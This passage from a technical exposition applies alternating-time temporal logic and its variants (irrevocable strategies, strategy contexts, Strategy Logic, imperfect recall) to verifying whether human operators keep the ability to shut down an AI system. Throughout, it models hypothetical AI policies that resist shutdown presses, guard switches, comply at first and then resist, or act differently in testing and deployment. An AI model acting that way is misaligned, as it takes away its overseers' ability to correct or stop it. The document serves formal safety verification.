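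Persistent shutdown ability, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, has the same truth value under both semantics. The empty coalition commits to nothing, so the update leaves the model unchanged, and no further ability operator appears inside ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F. Jamroga and Murano point out that ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩ means "on all paths" in every variant of the logic they consider, but the full coalition no longer reliably expresses "on some path" when strategies are irrevocable. Inside a commitment, "on some path, off" can be written as ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬off.

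### Committed agents have no choice left

Ågotnes and colleagues prove a general law that explains these results. Once a coalition C has committed to a strategy, any coalition C′ contained in C can force φ in the next state only if φ will be true there anyway. Inside the scope of ⟨⟨C⟩⟩, ⟨⟨C′⟩⟩X φ is therefore equivalent to ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X φ. If a nested coalition also has members outside C, only those members matter. Applying the law repeatedly removes from the nested coalitions every agent that has already committed, and the resulting formula is equivalent to the original.

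For maintainable shutdown ability, the result is ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(¬off ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F off). This is a contradiction because it requires that the AI is never off and also that it is certain to be off at some time.

The law also removes the distinction between shutdowns that last by themselves and shutdowns that humans must maintain. In standard ATL, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G off requires the first kind, while ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F⟨⟨H⟩⟩G off also allows the second. With irrevocable strategies the two formulas are equivalent, because the plan the humans committed to already includes their continued effort. A shutdown that would end as soon as the operators stopped paying attention would then satisfy ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G off, the formula meant for permanent shutdowns.

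Ågotnes and colleagues mention but do not develop a variant in which agents keep to a strategy only until they reach its goal. This would restore the distinction, because the humans would no longer be bound by their strategy once the AI was off.

Some familiar rules of ATL also fail when strategies are irrevocable. If a basic fact p is true in some possible next state, all the agents together can bring p about. In standard ATL, this remains true when any formula replaces p. Take the formula "everyone together could turn the AI off in the next step, and everyone together could leave it running", which is true in s0. If the humans wait and the AI works, the system stays in s0, so some possible next state satisfies the formula. But once both players have committed to irrevocable strategies, only one course of events remains, and on it the AI cannot be both on and off at the next step. Ågotnes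 and colleagues use a formula of this kind to show that replacing a basic fact with another formula can make a law of their logics false.

### A switch that depends on the AI's compliance

The question of commitment arises for the AI even in a very small model. Suppose the system has one running state, t0, and a permanent state, off. In t0 the humans can wait or press, and the AI can comply or resist. If the humans press and the AI complies in the same step, the system moves to off. Every other combination leaves it in t0.

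In standard ATL, ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is false in t0, although the AI could choose always to comply. G includes the present moment, and the humans cannot force a shutdown in t0 because the AI may resist every press. Jamroga and Murano describe the same effect in ⟨⟨os⟩⟩G⟨⟨a⟩⟩F print, a formula for an operating system that should enable a process to print. The process must be able to print no matter what the operating system does, even though the operating system chose its strategy to make printing possible.

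With irrevocable strategies (IATL), the formula is true in t0 because the AI commits to complying, the update removes "resist" from the model, and a press then leads to off. In general, if the formula is true in standard ATL, it is also true in IATL, because taking actions away from the AI never reduces what the humans can force.

However, when strategies are binding, the formula can be true even if the humans cannot guarantee a shutdown. In the system with two off switches, the humans press one switch at each step while the AI guards one. Whatever policy the AI commits to, the humans have a strategy that presses the unguarded switch at the first step, so the formula is true in IATL. Yet neither side can force the outcome in the original game. The humans' strategy is chosen after the AI's and can depend on it, so to find it in practice, they would have to know which switch the AI is about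 to guard.

The result changes again if the AI may commit to a policy that leaves some of its choices open. Jamroga and Murano define *nondeterministic* strategies, which permit a set of actions rather than prescribing a single one. If the AI commits to "guard either switch", no human strategy is certain to work. Such strategies may better model an AI system that selects some of its outputs at random.

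Jamroga and Murano need these strategies for *module checking*, the problem of deciding whether a system has a property in every environment, including environments that never use some of their options. In their example, a cash machine accepts deposits, but if nobody in the queue ever wants to make one, no deposit can happen. Their translation of module checking into standard ATL fails because it does not remove the unused options.

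### A policy that complies only at first

A memoryless policy must take the same action every time the system is in t0, so the AI can either always comply there or always resist. But a system might comply in the first round and resist from then on. That policy requires the AI to remember whether the first round is over, and IATL cannot represent this.

Ågotnes and colleagues therefore define a second logic, MIATL, with memory-based irrevocable strategies. They first unfold the model into a tree in which every node is a history of states. The state t0 at the start and t0 after one round are then different nodes, so the AI may act differently in them. Memory has no effect on which formulas are true in standard ATL, but it does when strategies are irrevocable. In the shared-resource example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is true at the start in MIATL and false in IATL, because waiting one step and then taking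 the resource requires memory.

The following formula, ψ, describes an option that is about to expire:

ψ = ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X off ∧ ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off

It means that the humans can shut the AI down in one step, and that in some possible next state they will no longer be able to. One can write ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩(ψ U ψ) to express that the AI has a policy under which ψ is true now, since "ψ until ψ" just means that ψ is true now. Jamroga and Murano also use this device.

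In MIATL this formula is true in t0 because the AI can comply in the first round and resist afterwards. The humans can shut it down by pressing at once, but they lose that option if they wait. In IATL the formula is false in t0, because the option never expires if the AI always complies, and there is no option if it always resists. Someone who checked only memoryless policies would wrongly conclude that this kind of delayed resistance is impossible in the model.

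The nested formula must also be evaluated using the full history so far. If the history started afresh each time, the AI would be in its first round in every state, and the policy would always look compliant. Bulling and colleagues find that keeping the past and discarding it give different results when strategies are persistent.

Even in IATL, the restriction to memoryless strategies applies only to the agents inside the brackets. Zhang, Song and Chen (2018) criticise this feature of ATL semantics in *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit*, because the same agent may have different powers in different parts of one formula. In ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, the AI's committed policy would be memoryless, whereas in a plain ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off the AI may use its whole memory against the humans. Zhang and colleagues propose recording what each agent can observe and remember in the model itself.

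### Merging equivalent states is no longer safe

We can also represent the delayed policy by adding the memory to the model. Let t1 be a copy of t0. The system moves to t1 if the AI is still running after the first round, and stays there until the AI is off. The memoryless policy "comply in t0, resist in t1" now does what the delayed policy needed memory to do, and ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩(ψ U ψ) is true in t0 even in IATL.

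Yet standard ATL has no formula that distinguishes t0 from t1. The two states are *bisimilar*, meaning that the same propositions are true in both, and whatever a coalition can do in one, it can match in the other, with bisimilar results. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas of standard ATL, and that this fails for both IATL and MIATL.

The counterexample has two agents. The second agent chooses between two states that are alike, and in each of them the first agent can either move to a state where p is true or stay where p is false. If the first agent commits to moving in one and staying in the other, the second agent's choice decides whether p will be true. A second model merges the two states into one. The first agent must then do the same thing whichever action the second agent picks, so the second agent no longer has a choice about p. Memory does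 not help, because both actions produce the same history of states.

Engineers often merge equivalent states to make a model small enough to check. This is harmless for persistent shutdown ability in standard ATL, but if a formula contains a binding AI policy, merging can remove the policies that treat two similar situations differently, such as a test and real use.

### The cost of checking binding strategies

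For standard ATL, a program can check a formula in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model, because it can work from the innermost formula outwards and store, for each state, whether a nested formula is true there. With irrevocable strategies, the truth of a nested formula depends on which strategy is in force, so this method does not work unmodified.

Ågotnes and colleagues sketch an algorithm for IATL that guesses a strategy for the coalition, deletes all transitions inconsistent with it, and runs an ordinary CTL checker on what remains. They show that the problem is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely to exist. They also place it in Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to a solver for NP problems.

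A note at the top of their article now limits these results to formulas in *positive normal form*, where negation appears only directly before basic propositions. The formula ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off has this form. The formulas ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off and ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩(ψ U ψ) do not, because they negate an ability. The bounds therefore do not apply to them as written.

### Strategy contexts

IATL binds every agent that has chosen a strategy. For shutdown, it would be better to bind the AI to its policy and leave the humans free to change their plans. ATL with *strategy contexts* makes this possible. *ATL with Strategy Contexts and Bounded Memory* (Brihaye, Da Costa and colleagues, 2008) is an early treatment of it.

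A strategy context records the strategies chosen so far. Its ability operator, ⟨·C·⟩, adds new strategies for the members of C, replacing any they already have, and keeps the strategies of all other agents. According to *On Qualitative Preference in Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategy Contexts* (2025), the coalition's strategies, combined with those in the context, must enforce the goal whatever the remaining players do. Another operator, written here as (|C|), deletes the strategies of C from the context.

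For an AI with a fixed policy, the formula is ⟨·AI·⟩G⟨·H·⟩F off. It is true in t0 because the AI's commitment to comply still binds when the humans choose their strategy. Maintainable shutdown ability becomes ⟨·H·⟩G(¬off ∧ ⟨·H·⟩F off), which is true in s0 because the second ⟨·H·⟩ replaces the humans' plan to keep restoring with a plan to press.

| Formula | State | Standard ATL | IATL | Strategy contexts |
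|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainable shutdown ability | s0 | true | false | true |
| Persistent shutdown ability | s0 | false | false | false |
| The AI can keep the humans' option open | s0 | true | true | true |
| The AI can keep the humans' option open | t0 | false | true | true |

Because the record accumulates, a writer can also combine the two requirements:

⟨·AI·⟩⟨·H·⟩G(¬off ∧ ⟨·H·⟩F off)

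This means the AI has a policy under which the humans can leave it running and still shut it down whenever they like. It is true in t0.

Laroussinie and Markey (2014), in *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts*, illustrate the logic with a server that controls a resource shared by several clients. The server should have a policy that never lets two clients in at once and always leaves each client some way of getting access. The server therefore cooperates with each client, while the clients may conflict with one another. Similarly, for an AI that answers to both an operator and a regulator, ⟨·AI·⟩G(⟨·operator·⟩F off ∧ ⟨·regulator·⟩F off) requires a single policy under which either of them can always shut it down without the other's help.

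*Satisfiability of ATL with strategy contexts* (2013) gives a way to rewrite formulas with G that is useful for reading them. With only two players and an empty record, ⟨·AI·⟩G⟨·H·⟩F off is equivalent to

⟨·AI·⟩¬⟨·H·⟩F¬⟨·H·⟩F off

The AI has a policy under which the humans cannot bring about a state where they lack shutdown ability. The equivalence depends on the set of agents. If a cloud provider is a third player, it has to join the humans in the first ⟨·H·⟩, since its actions could also lead to such a state.

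Laroussinie and Markey show that ATL and ATL* are equally expressive when both have strategy contexts. ATL with strategy contexts can therefore express that the humans can ensure the AI is off from some time on, which standard ATL cannot. For two players, one formula for this is ⟨·H·⟩¬⟨·AI·⟩¬⟨·∅·⟩F⟨·∅·⟩G off. Once both players' strategies are in the context, only one path remains, and the two empty-coalition operators describe that path.

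When strategies stay binding, checking a formula with k nested strategy operators is k-EXPTIME-complete, so the worst-case running time is a tower of k exponentials. For ⟨·AI·⟩G⟨·H·⟩F off, k is two. Laroussinie and Markey show that the problem is PSPACE-complete if all strategies are memoryless, so a program needs only a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take exponential time.

This last bound also applies to IATL formulas with negated abilities. Once we remove from the nested coalitions any agents that have already committed, no agent is named twice, and the two semantics agree. Checking memoryless policies therefore takes much less computation, but the example of delayed resistance shows that other policies matter too.

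Designers may also want to know whether any system could satisfy a list of requirements. No algorithm can always answer this for requirements that use strategy contexts, but Laroussinie and Markey show that one exists if the players move in turns.

### Strategy Logic

*Strategy Logic* gives strategies names. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced it for two players who take turns. *Reasoning About Strategies* (Mogavero, Murano and colleagues, 2017) uses a more general version in which any number of players move simultaneously. A formula can state that there is a strategy x (∃x) or that something holds for all strategies x (∀x). It can also assign a strategy to an agent, as in (AI, y), which means the AI follows y. An agent keeps its strategy until the formula assigns it another one.

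Shutdown ability is ∃x∀y(H, x)(AI, y)F off. The formula in which the AI can keep the humans' option open has two versions:

- If the AI's policy is binding: ∃y∀x(AI, y)(H, x)G ∃z(H, z)F off
- If the AI may change its mind: ∃y∀x(AI, y)(H, x)G ∃z∀w(H, z)(AI, w)F off

In both versions, y is the policy that the AI follows until the humans decide to shut it down, and z is the humans' strategy for shutting it down. The second version adds the assignment (AI, w), with "for all w" in front of it, so the humans have to succeed against any new policy the AI adopts. The formula itself shows whether the AI is bound to y, whereas in ATL this depends on a semantics stated elsewhere.

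A formula can also assign the same strategy y to two agents, such as two copies of an AI model, AI₁ and AI₂, that follow the same policy. ATL with strategy contexts cannot express this directly, since each operator chooses a separate strategy for each agent. Mogavero and colleagues describe that logic as a proper sublogic of Strategy Logic.

In *Dependences in Strategy Logic*, Gardy, Bouyer and Markey (2017) point out a drawback of naming strategies. In a formula of the form ∀y∃z, the strategy z may depend on everything in y, including what y would do after histories that never occur. If y is the AI's strategy and z is the humans', the humans' reaction in one situation could depend on how the AI would have behaved in a different one. They also study narrower readings in which z may depend only on what y prescribes along the current history. These readings do not solve the problem of the two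 switches, because z may still depend on the AI's present move.

Checking Strategy Logic formulas is at least as hard as checking formulas of ATL with strategy contexts. Gardy and colleagues classify the problem as TOWER-complete, so no fixed number of nested exponentials bounds the running time for all formulas. Mogavero and colleagues single out *One-Goal Strategy Logic*, in which each block of quantifiers assigns strategies to all agents and is followed by a single temporal goal. Checking it is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as for ATL*. The version with a revocable AI policy fits this pattern because its inner formula assigns strategies to both players, but the version with a binding policy does not, because its inner formula uses the strategy y, which is chosen outside it.

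### Using an ability more than once

A shutdown may be needed only once, but operators might want to pause an AI repeatedly. *Towards an Updatable Strategy Logic* (Chareton, Brunel and Chemouil, 2013) distinguishes between *one-shot* and *sustainable* capability. An agent with a one-shot capability can achieve something whenever it likes but may lose the capability by using it, whereas a sustainable capability remains after use.

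Revocable strategies can express only the first. Fully binding strategies do not work either, because they leave the agent nothing to decide. Chareton and colleagues let an agent add a second strategy if the two are compatible. Here a strategy prescribes a set of possible next states, and two strategies are compatible if their sets always overlap. If they conflict, the earlier one takes precedence, so a formula that requires two contradictory plans is false.

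For pausing, the humans would first commit to a broad policy, such as keeping the control channel working, and each pause would have to be a special case of that policy. They have the sustainable capability only if no pause ever requires them to abandon the policy. In a model where a pause lets the AI cut the control channel, they could have the one-shot capability but not the sustainable one.

### Naming the policy that is actually deployed

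Each of these formulas is true if the AI has some policy that keeps the humans' option open. But a developer who is about to release a system needs to know whether that system's particular policy does so. *Counterfactual ATL*, which van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge proposed in 2005, has an operator for this case. As Ågotnes and colleagues describe it, C_i(σ, φ) means that φ would be true if agent i committed to the strategy σ. Formally, one updates the model with σ and evaluates φ in the updated model.

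For an AI with policy σ, the requirement is

C_AI(σ, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off)

In t0, the formula is true if σ is "always comply" and false if σ is "always resist". The humans can still change their plans, since only the AI's actions have been removed from the model.

Ågotnes and colleagues point out that neither logic can replace the other. IATL has no way to name a strategy or refer to the same one in two places. Counterfactual ATL cannot in general express that some strategy exists, because its language may not have a name for every strategy.

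If the policy is given as a table of states and actions, checking this formula takes little computation. The checker deletes the actions the AI will not take and runs the ordinary ATL algorithm on the smaller model. The other logics take much more computation because they require a search through all possible policies. A policy with limited memory can be handled the same way by adding the contents of its memory to the states, as with t1. Such a table is hard to obtain for a real AI system, because nobody has written down its behaviour in this form.

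### Intentions, frozen policies and retraining

Ågotnes and colleagues associate revocable strategies with intentions, which an agent controls and may abandon. They associate irrevocable strategies with commitments that the agent can no longer change, or with the view of an outside observer who knows exactly how the agent will behave. They do not claim that either semantics is the right one.

The humans' plan to leave an AI running is an intention. An organisation that decides every day not to use its off switch still has the switch, so the humans' strategies should be revocable in any formula about an unused option. The exceptions are plans built into machinery, such as an automatic controller that nobody can override in time.

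A binding strategy is appropriate for the AI if its policy is frozen, meaning that nothing can change how it responds to a given history. A frozen policy may still depend on memory, even with fixed model weights, because a system that keeps notes or a long conversation may behave differently when it returns to the same state. The formula must then allow for memory. If the policy is also known, developers can use counterfactual ATL to check directly whether humans can always shut the AI down under that policy. If it is unknown, the truth of ⟨·AI·⟩G⟨·H·⟩F off shows only that a suitable policy exists, and developers still have to find out whether theirs is one.

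If other people can retrain the AI, or it can modify itself, the policy that the developers examined may not be the one the humans will face. Standard ATL covers this case by allowing for any behaviour at all. That may be too strict for a system that changes only at known moments, and strategy contexts offer a compromise. Let "updated" be a proposition that becomes true when somebody changes the AI:

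⟨·AI·⟩G((¬updated → ⟨·H·⟩X off) ∧ (updated → (|AI|)⟨·∅·⟩G⟨·H·⟩F off))

Until the first update, the humans can shut the AI down in one step as long as it follows its current policy. From the update on, the operator (|AI|) removes that policy from the record, and the humans must keep the ability to shut the AI down whatever it does. The first part of the formula uses X because a slower shutdown might still be under way when the update arrives.

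## Deciding what the humans observe and remember

In every strategy described so far, the humans know which state the system is in. They press in s0 and restore in s1. An operator whose control panel looks the same in both states cannot follow that rule. Once the model represents what the humans observe, the truth of ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off may therefore change, and what they remember also starts to matter.

### Memory when everything is visible

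If the humans always know the current state, memory makes no difference to whether an ATL formula is true. Suppose ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true in some state of a finite model. Then there is a smallest number of steps within which the humans can force the AI off. Until the AI is off, they always have an action that lowers that number whatever the AI does, and they can choose it from the current state alone. For G, the humans need an action that keeps the system among the states where the formula is true, which they can also choose from the current state alone. Bulling and Jamroga prove the result for models with infinitely many states as well in *Comparing Variants of Strategic Ability* (2014).

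Memory begins to matter in ATL*, where several goals can share one ⟨⟨C⟩⟩. Suppose the humans want the AI to run for one more step and want to be sure of shutting it down afterwards:

⟨⟨H⟩⟩(X ¬off ∧ F off)

A memoryless strategy must choose the same action every time the system is in s0. Pressing violates the first half of the goal, restoring keeps the system in s0 forever, and waiting allows the AI to stay on forever. The strategy "restore once, then press" succeeds, but the humans have to remember whether they have already restored. Bulling and Jamroga use the example of a robot that can either clean or deliver a package from the same starting state, and can do both only if it remembers which one it has done.

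The nested formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩X(¬off ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off) is true in s0 even for humans without memory, because the inner operator lets them replace "restore" with "press".

Such combined goals require little memory. *Game-Theoretic Semantics for ATL+ with Applications to Model Checking* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2021) studies the language that adds "and", "or" and "not" between simple goals like the two above. If a path achieves a goal such as F off, it does so at a definite step, and the players can ignore that goal afterwards. Checking this language is PSPACE-complete, but takes only polynomial time if the number of goals a formula may combine is bounded. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) notes that finite memory is always enough for all of ATL* on finite models. With memoryless strategies, checking ATL* is PSPACE-complete instead of 2EXPTIME-complete.

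### States that look alike

To represent limited observation, the modeller adds a relation for each agent linking the states that look the same to it. The agent must have the same actions available in linked states, because otherwise it could tell the states apart by its available actions.

A *uniform strategy* prescribes the same action in situations the agent cannot tell apart. A situation is a state for a memoryless agent and a history for an agent with recall. Two histories look the same if they have the same length and their states look the same at every step, so an agent with recall always knows how many steps have passed.

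Suppose the humans cannot tell s0 from s1 in the main example, though they recognise s2 and off. A memoryless uniform strategy must prescribe the same action in s0 and s1. Pressing shuts the AI down from s0, but from s1 the system stays in s1 if the AI works and moves to s2 if it reroutes. Restoring leads to s0 from either state, and the strategy then prescribes restoring again, so the system never reaches off. Waiting never turns the AI off. So no memoryless uniform strategy guarantees a shutdown from both states.

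With recall, the humans can shut the AI down with "restore, then press". Restoring puts the system in s0 wherever it started, and pressing then works. The humans don't need to find out whether the AI had rerouted anything.

Bulling and Jamroga give a similar example in which two robots push a carriage around three positions. One robot cannot tell position 0 from position 2, and the other cannot tell 0 from 1. If one robot pushes for three steps while the other waits, both then know where the carriage is, and they can take it to position 1 and keep it there. They cannot do this with a memoryless strategy.

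Limited observation also changes what the humans must do to keep shutdown possible. With full observation they could wait in s0 and restore only when the system reached s1, but this rule is no longer uniform. Instead, they can restore immediately and then at every second step. Between two restorations the AI can reroute only once, which is not enough to reach s2. Maintainable shutdown ability, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(¬off ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off), therefore stays true in s0 and s1 for humans with recall.

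Some familiar laws of ATL fail under limited observation. With full observation, if the humans can force a next state in which they have shutdown ability, they already have it. Bulling and Jamroga show that this is false for memoryless agents who cannot see everything. In their example, a man wants to shoot a rubber duck in one of two closed cells. He can look into the cells, but they close again before he can shoot, and then everything looks as it did before. No memoryless plan works, because it would have to prescribe both looking and shooting for the same scene. Yet he can look first, and then he knows a plan that works. The usual algorithm for ATL relies on laws of this kind to build long strategies out of single steps, so it gives wrong results here.

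### Having a plan and knowing that it works

There are two common ways to define ability under limited observation. *Objective ability* means the humans have a uniform strategy that succeeds on every path from the actual state. *Subjective ability* means they have a single uniform strategy that succeeds from every state they consider possible, so they can identify it themselves. Bulling and Jamroga mention a master's student who follows a supervisor's hint. The student can carry out the strategy but may not know that it is right, so the student has only objective ability.

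In the main example, with s0 and s1 looking alike, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off has these truth values:

| Humans | s0 | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full observation | true | true |
| Memoryless, objective ability | true | false |
| Memoryless, subjective ability | false | false |
| With recall, objective ability | true | true |
| With recall, subjective ability | true | true |

Memoryless humans have objective ability in s0 because pressing would actually work there. But they have no reason to trust that it will, since s1 looks the same to them and pressing there would waste a step. When the system moves from s0 to s1, they lose objective ability without being able to notice. They cannot lose subjective ability unnoticed as long as H is a single player, because subjective ability has the same truth value in all states that look alike to H.

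Subjective ability is usually the right notion for an off switch, because in an emergency the operators have to pick the right action themselves. Objective ability suits cases where someone better informed tells them what to do. If s2 also looked the same to the humans as s0 and s1, they would have no subjective ability in any of the three states, even with recall, because no strategy succeeds from s2. If they could tell s2 apart by inspection, they would regain subjective ability in s0 and s1 without any change to the switch.

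If the model represents the operators, managers and data-centre staff as separate players, it also needs a rule for what they know as a group. Under the usual rule for subjective ability, their strategy must succeed from every state that at least one of them considers possible. A weaker rule lets them pool their observations, so the strategy needs to succeed only from states that all of them consider possible. Treating the humans as one player means assuming that they immediately share everything they see.

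Limits on observation and memory apply only to the coalition inside the brackets, so a negative result may be misleading, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In their example of autonomous cars with partial views, a positive result conclusively shows that some of the cars can reach a goal, but a negative result may arise because the check let the other cars act with full information and memory.

In the earlier example in which the AI guards one of two switches, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is false. If the model gives the AI no memory, as Zhang and colleagues' version allows, the AI must guard the same switch every time, so the humans can shut it down by trying each switch in turn.

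### Two switches behind a panel

The standard semantics of ATL with recall has a peculiarity that appears only in nested formulas. Bulling and colleagues illustrate it with a shell game in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*. A shuffler puts a ball into one of two open shells while the guesser watches, then turns the shells over. The guesser then picks one.

A shutdown example can have the same structure. At the start, the AI decides which one of two off switches is live. The humans see which one it is while the control panel is open, but the live switch works only after the panel has closed.

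| State | What can happen | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| w0 | the AI makes the left or the right switch live | L1 or R1 |
| L1, R1 | the humans see the live switch, and the panel closes | L2 from L1, R2 from R1 |
| L2, R2 | the humans wait | no change |
| L2, R2 | the humans throw the live switch | off |
| L2, R2 | the humans throw the dead switch | stuck |
| off, stuck | nothing | no change |

In the state *stuck*, the AI keeps running and neither switch works any more, so the humans cannot recover from throwing the wrong switch. The humans cannot tell L2 from R2, but they can tell all other states apart. All abilities in this example are subjective.

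In w0, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true because the humans can remember which switch was live and throw it once the panel has closed. This strategy is uniform because the histories w0, L1, L2 and w0, R1, R2 look different to the humans at the second state.

To evaluate ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off in L2, the standard semantics starts a new history containing only L2. The humans can't distinguish this history from one containing only R2, so a strategy has to succeed from both. If they throw the left switch, they fail from R2, and if they throw the right one, they fail from L2. Waiting gives them no new information. The formula is therefore false in both L2 and R2.

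As a result, ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true in w0. Whichever switch the AI makes live, the humans have no shutdown ability two steps later under the standard semantics. So in w0 the AI can deprive the humans of that ability whatever they do, even though they also have a strategy that guarantees shutdown.

If off is permanent, the two claims cannot both be true with full observation, as the section on nested formulas showed. In L2 the humans could still continue their strategy, but under the standard semantics they must choose a new one without the observation the old one relied on.

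### Keeping observations inside nested formulas

Bulling and colleagues trace this behaviour to the older logic on which ATL is based. Its designers assumed that a system's future behaviour depends only on its current state. That assumption makes state-by-state checking possible, but an agent with recall can know different things on two visits to the same state, because its knowledge depends on the past.

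Their alternative, *truly perfect recall*, evaluates a formula after a whole history h, where the standard semantics uses only its last state. For F the condition becomes:

- ⟨⟨C⟩⟩F φ is true after h if C has uniform strategies f such that, for every history h′ that some member of C cannot tell from h, φ is true now or later on every continuation of h′ that f allows.

After the history w0, L1, L2, the humans consider no other history possible, so "throw the left switch" is enough. The two semantics give these results in w0:

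| Formula | Standard recall | Truly perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | true | true |
| ⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F¬⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | true | false |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | false | true |
| ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G(¬off ∧ ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off) | false | true |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off | false | false |

The AI can no longer take away the humans' ability to shut it down, because they can throw the right switch, and they know which switch that is until they throw one.

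The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off means that, whatever anyone does, the humans will be able to force a shutdown two steps from now. Nobody can throw a switch within those two steps, so the formula isolates the effect of memory. It is true if the humans remember what they saw and false otherwise.

Persistent shutdown ability, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off, is false under both semantics, because the humans may throw the dead switch even if they know it is dead, which leads to stuck. A formula about all later times can separate the two semantics only if it excludes what happens after a throw. Let "thrown" be true in off and stuck. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩(⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off W thrown) means that the humans keep the ability to shut the AI down unless and until they throw a switch. It is false in w0 under the standard semantics and true there under truly perfect recall.

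The result for maintainable shutdown ability matters most in practice. Under the standard semantics, maintainable shutdown ability is false while ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true, which implies that the humans should shut the AI down now. This is a false alarm if they remember which switch is live, because they can then wait as long as they like.

Agents with truly perfect recall can still forget their own actions. Bulling and colleagues give an example in which a single player has two actions that lead to states that look alike. Only one of these states leads to a win. The player can win by choosing the right action, but a nested formula evaluated one step later is false because a history records states but not actions. They suggest including the last action in the state when it matters. In a shutdown model, the state would then include which switches the operators have already tried.

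Binding the AI to its strategy, as strategy contexts do, does not solve the problem either. Bulling and colleagues show this with a shell game in which the shuffler can swap the shells at the last moment. In the shutdown version, the AI could make the other switch live in the same step that the humans throw one. If the AI commits to a strategy, the humans have a successful reply to it from w0. But under the standard treatment of recall, ⟨·AI·⟩F¬⟨·H·⟩F off is still true at w0, because the humans lose their observation when they choose a new strategy in L2 or R2.

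*Relentful Strategic Reasoning in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Mogavero, Murano and Vardi, 2010) defines a memoryful version of ATL* in which a nested goal covers the whole play, including the part that has already happened. For example, a nested requirement that the system never enters s1 is false after any visit to s1, however long ago. Checking this logic is no harder than checking ATL*. As Bulling and colleagues note, it assumes full observation, so it does not address what the humans have forgotten.

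### Where the two semantics agree

Bulling and colleagues prove that standard and truly perfect recall give the same truth values in two cases. One is full observation, where the current state already contains all the information the humans need to choose a new strategy.

Remembering the past also makes no difference to objective ability under limited observation, which the authors find surprising. This is because objective ability depends only on what can happen after the actual history. All the histories that matter begin with the same past, so remembering it doesn't help tell them apart.

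In the two-switch example, objective ability gives the same results as truly perfect recall. In L2, "throw the left switch" is a uniform strategy that succeeds from the actual state. Now suppose the panel is closed from the start, so the humans never see which switch is live. ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is still objectively true in L2, where throwing the left switch would work, and in R2, where throwing the right one would. So ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is true in w0, although the humans would have to guess. The simple formula ⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off is false in w0 because no single uniform strategy works for both choices the AI can make there. So the humans would gain an ability over two steps without learning anything.

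Bulling and colleagues recommend considering objective ability as an alternative because it takes less computation to check. It is a risky substitute in nested shutdown formulas because humans can count as able to shut the AI down even when they would need luck to do so.

### What a program can check

For a single player with recall, checking standard ATL under limited observation takes exponential time in the worst case, and so does checking objective ability. Under truly perfect recall, checking formulas with k nested ability operators, not counting ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩, is k-EXPTIME-complete. The formula ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨H⟩⟩F off has depth one, so it can be checked in exponential time. Maintainable shutdown ability has depth two, so checking it can take doubly exponential time.

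Memoryless strategies are much easier to handle. According to *I Would If I Could* (2026), checking ATL with limited observation and memoryless strategies is Δ₂ᴾ-complete. The algorithm works like the one for IATL, but it guesses only uniform strategies and handles the innermost abilities first. In the main example, if the humans can't tell s0 from s1, it would only have to try waiting, pressing and restoring as the common action for both states.

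All these results assume the model is an explicit list of states. If a short program describes the system instead, the number of states can be exponential in the program's length. Even with full observation, checking ATL then becomes EXPTIME-complete for one common modelling language. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) identifies problems in Huang, Chen and Su's earlier classification of memoryless strategies under limited observation in such models, and gives corrected bounds for both objective and subjective ability.

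No algorithm can check every case in which several humans with recall and different observations have to act together. Dima and Tiplea proved this in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011) by reducing the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, to checking ability in a model with three players. The formula only requires that two of the players can together keep a condition true forever. This needs no nesting, so the result also holds for truly perfect recall. It also holds if the players take turns.

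So it matters whether H stands for one person or several. The problem is undecidable for coalitions such as an on-site operator and a remote regulator who must act together but cannot communicate. It becomes decidable again if they share all their observations, because they can then be treated as one player.

If all players can be ranked so that each observes at least as much as those below, one can also decide whether a group of them can win a game. *On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) uses this known result. For a shutdown, an AI that sees everything could be at the top, followed by an operator who sees everything the regulator sees, and then the regulator. This ranking fails if the regulator receives even one report that the operator does not.

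### Matching the model to the team

A memoryless uniform strategy is like an emergency card that tells the operator what to do for each appearance of the panel. If the formula is true for such strategies, anyone who can read the card can shut the AI down. In the main example, no such card exists when s0 and s1 look alike. A two-line procedure, "restore, then press", would work if the operator remembered which line comes next.

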